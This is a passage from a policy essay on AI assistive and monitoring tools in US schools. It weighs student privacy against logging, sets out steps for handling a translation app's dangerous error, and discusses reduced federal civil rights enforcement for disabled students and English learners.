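The record of activity-monitoring software in American schools is a good reason for caution about logging everything students do with a tool. Many schools use this software, which scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. In 2025, the Associated Press reported that one such product, Gaggle, had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. The same year, a district in Washington State accidentally gave reporters nearly 3,500 unredacted student documents that its monitoring software had collected. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, nearly six in ten students at schools with such software said they held back their true thoughts online because of it.

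Few studies measure the effect on disabled students separately, but there are good reasons to expect them to fare worse. The Penn State research showed that software that rates tone can treat "deaf" or "blind" as a warning sign. A student who speaks through a device also produces far more text for the software to scan. Suppose the software raises one false alarm per 10,000 messages. A classmate who writes ten messages a day on a school account will have one false alarm in about five and a half school years. The student who uses a device might write 300 a day, and will have about five false alarms every year. These numbers are invented, but the student who uses a device would have more false alarms whatever the software's error rate.

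Full logging lets staff look up exactly what the tool produced if something goes wrong. But nobody can read every log, so the district would probably scan them with another AI system, which would make its own errors. Sampling exposes much less, because a checker can read 30 worksheets a month without ever seeing a private conversation, though a small sample will miss rare errors. Voluntary reports let students control what they share but miss any problems they don't notice.

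The right way to monitor depends on whose words they are. The school owns its worksheets and letters, so it can keep copies and check samples freely. For the girl's own speech, it should rely on what she reports and on occasional tests with made-up messages. It should keep full logs only to track down a fault, and only for a short period that she and her family agree to.

Although a school without logs might miss a child in danger, it can protect her the way it protects her classmates, by relying on adults who listen.

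### Responding to a failure

Suppose the February update makes the boy's translation app drop the word "not" from an instruction never to heat a sealed test tube. An aide who reads Spanish notices before the experiment starts. The school should then do the following:

1. **Stop the harm and keep his access.** That day, the school stops using the app for laboratory instructions and has an interpreter explain them by phone. The boy keeps the app for ordinary reading unless checks find problems there too. If the girl's phrase prediction failed, the school would switch off the prediction and leave her the tablet. Burch and colleagues recommend contracts that let a district suspend an AI feature without giving up the whole product.
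2. **Look for others.** Staff find out which students received instructions from the same version and recheck the texts that could do harm.
3. **Tell the family in their language.** Someone explains what went wrong, what the boy may have read, what he will use for now and how to complain. A person should translate this message, since the app has just failed.
4. **Fix or replace the tool.** When the supplier has corrected the fault, the district repeats the failed sentence and adds new ones. Thirty clean checks would still allow an error rate of 10%, so a translator keeps reviewing laboratory instructions. If the supplier misses the deadline for a fix, the district changes products.
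5. **Share the finding.** The district tells the supplier, every school that uses the app and any districts that pool their checks, without details that identify the boy.

Nondisclosure agreements can limit what a district shares about its AI products. New York's education department told parents that such agreements with suppliers kept it from naming its AI products, BetaNYC reported, although a city report on algorithmic tools had already named seven of them. A district shouldn't sign an agreement that prevents it from warning other schools about a dangerous error.

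### Who can enforce this?

If a school ignores a failure, the family's usual free option has been to file a complaint with the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights. Parents don't need a lawyer to file, and the office can require the district to change. But the office has much less capacity than it did. GAO found that in March 2025 the department sent layoff notices to 299 of the office's roughly 575 staff and closed seven of its 12 regional offices. The department rescinded the notices in January 2026.

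From March to September 2025, the office received 9,269 complaints and resolved 7,072, about 90% of them by dismissal. The 90% figure covers only resolved complaints, although DREDF, a disability rights organization, describes it as a share of new complaints. Dismissals were already common before the cuts, at 81% of resolved complaints in 2019–20.

The drop in agreements requiring schools to fix a problem is clearer evidence of decline. The office reached 112 of these agreements in 2025, down from 507 the year before, according to The Arc's *HELP Committee Report Finds OCR Reached a 12-Year Low in Enforceable Relief*, which summarizes a Senate committee staff report. That report, the Senate HELP Committee's *Justice Denied* (2026), found no agreements in 15 states and Puerto Rico. One Ohio mother complained in spring 2024 that other students were bullying her daughter over her hearing aids,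 and two years later she had stopped checking on the case, according to The Express' *Families of kids with disabilities warn Education Department changes could break a flawed system* (2026).

In June 2026, the administration announced that it would move civil rights enforcement to the Justice Department and special education oversight to the Department of Health and Human Services, as NPR's *Trump further guts Education Dept* (2026) reported. Klein (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Shifts Civil Rights to the Justice Dept*, explains that the change matters to individual families because the Office for Civil Rights must consider every complaint, while the Justice Department chooses its cases and usually sues. The Office for Civil Rights received 22,687 complaints in fiscal year 2024. The Justice Department's education section has typically had about 40 attorneys, but former employees said it recently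 had as few as half a dozen staff. Neither department would tell Klein whether the government will still consider every complaint.

Kenneth Marcus, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, argues that the Justice Department "has a bigger hammer" and may get better results against widespread discrimination. That could help if a whole district left English learners without translation, but it is less likely to help one child whose captions don't work. The regional offices also used to notice when they received many similar complaints about a district, which is another form of pooling.

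Under the IDEA, anyone, including a disabled student's family, can still file a complaint with the state education department, which generally has 60 days to decide. Arizona Capitol Times' *Federal cutbacks shift education-related civil rights issues to state* reports that advocates in Arizona expect families to turn to the state system. Families can also sue, and a lawyer who advises districts told Klein that more seem to be doing so. In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court made some of these cases easier to win by ruling that students don't have to prove bad faith or gross misjudgment by the school.

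The boy has fewer options because he has no disability, so the IDEA process doesn't cover him. Federal investigators have helped English learners before. A case that began in 2010 led Los Angeles to overhaul instruction for more than 150,000 students. But the layoffs closed the Education Department's English Language Acquisition office, K-12 Dive reported. His parents could sue under the Equal Educational Opportunities Act, though few families would go to court over a translation app. A district can give them a more practical route by naming an official outside the school who takes complaints in Spanish, must answer within ten school days, and can order the school to provide an interpreter in the meantime.
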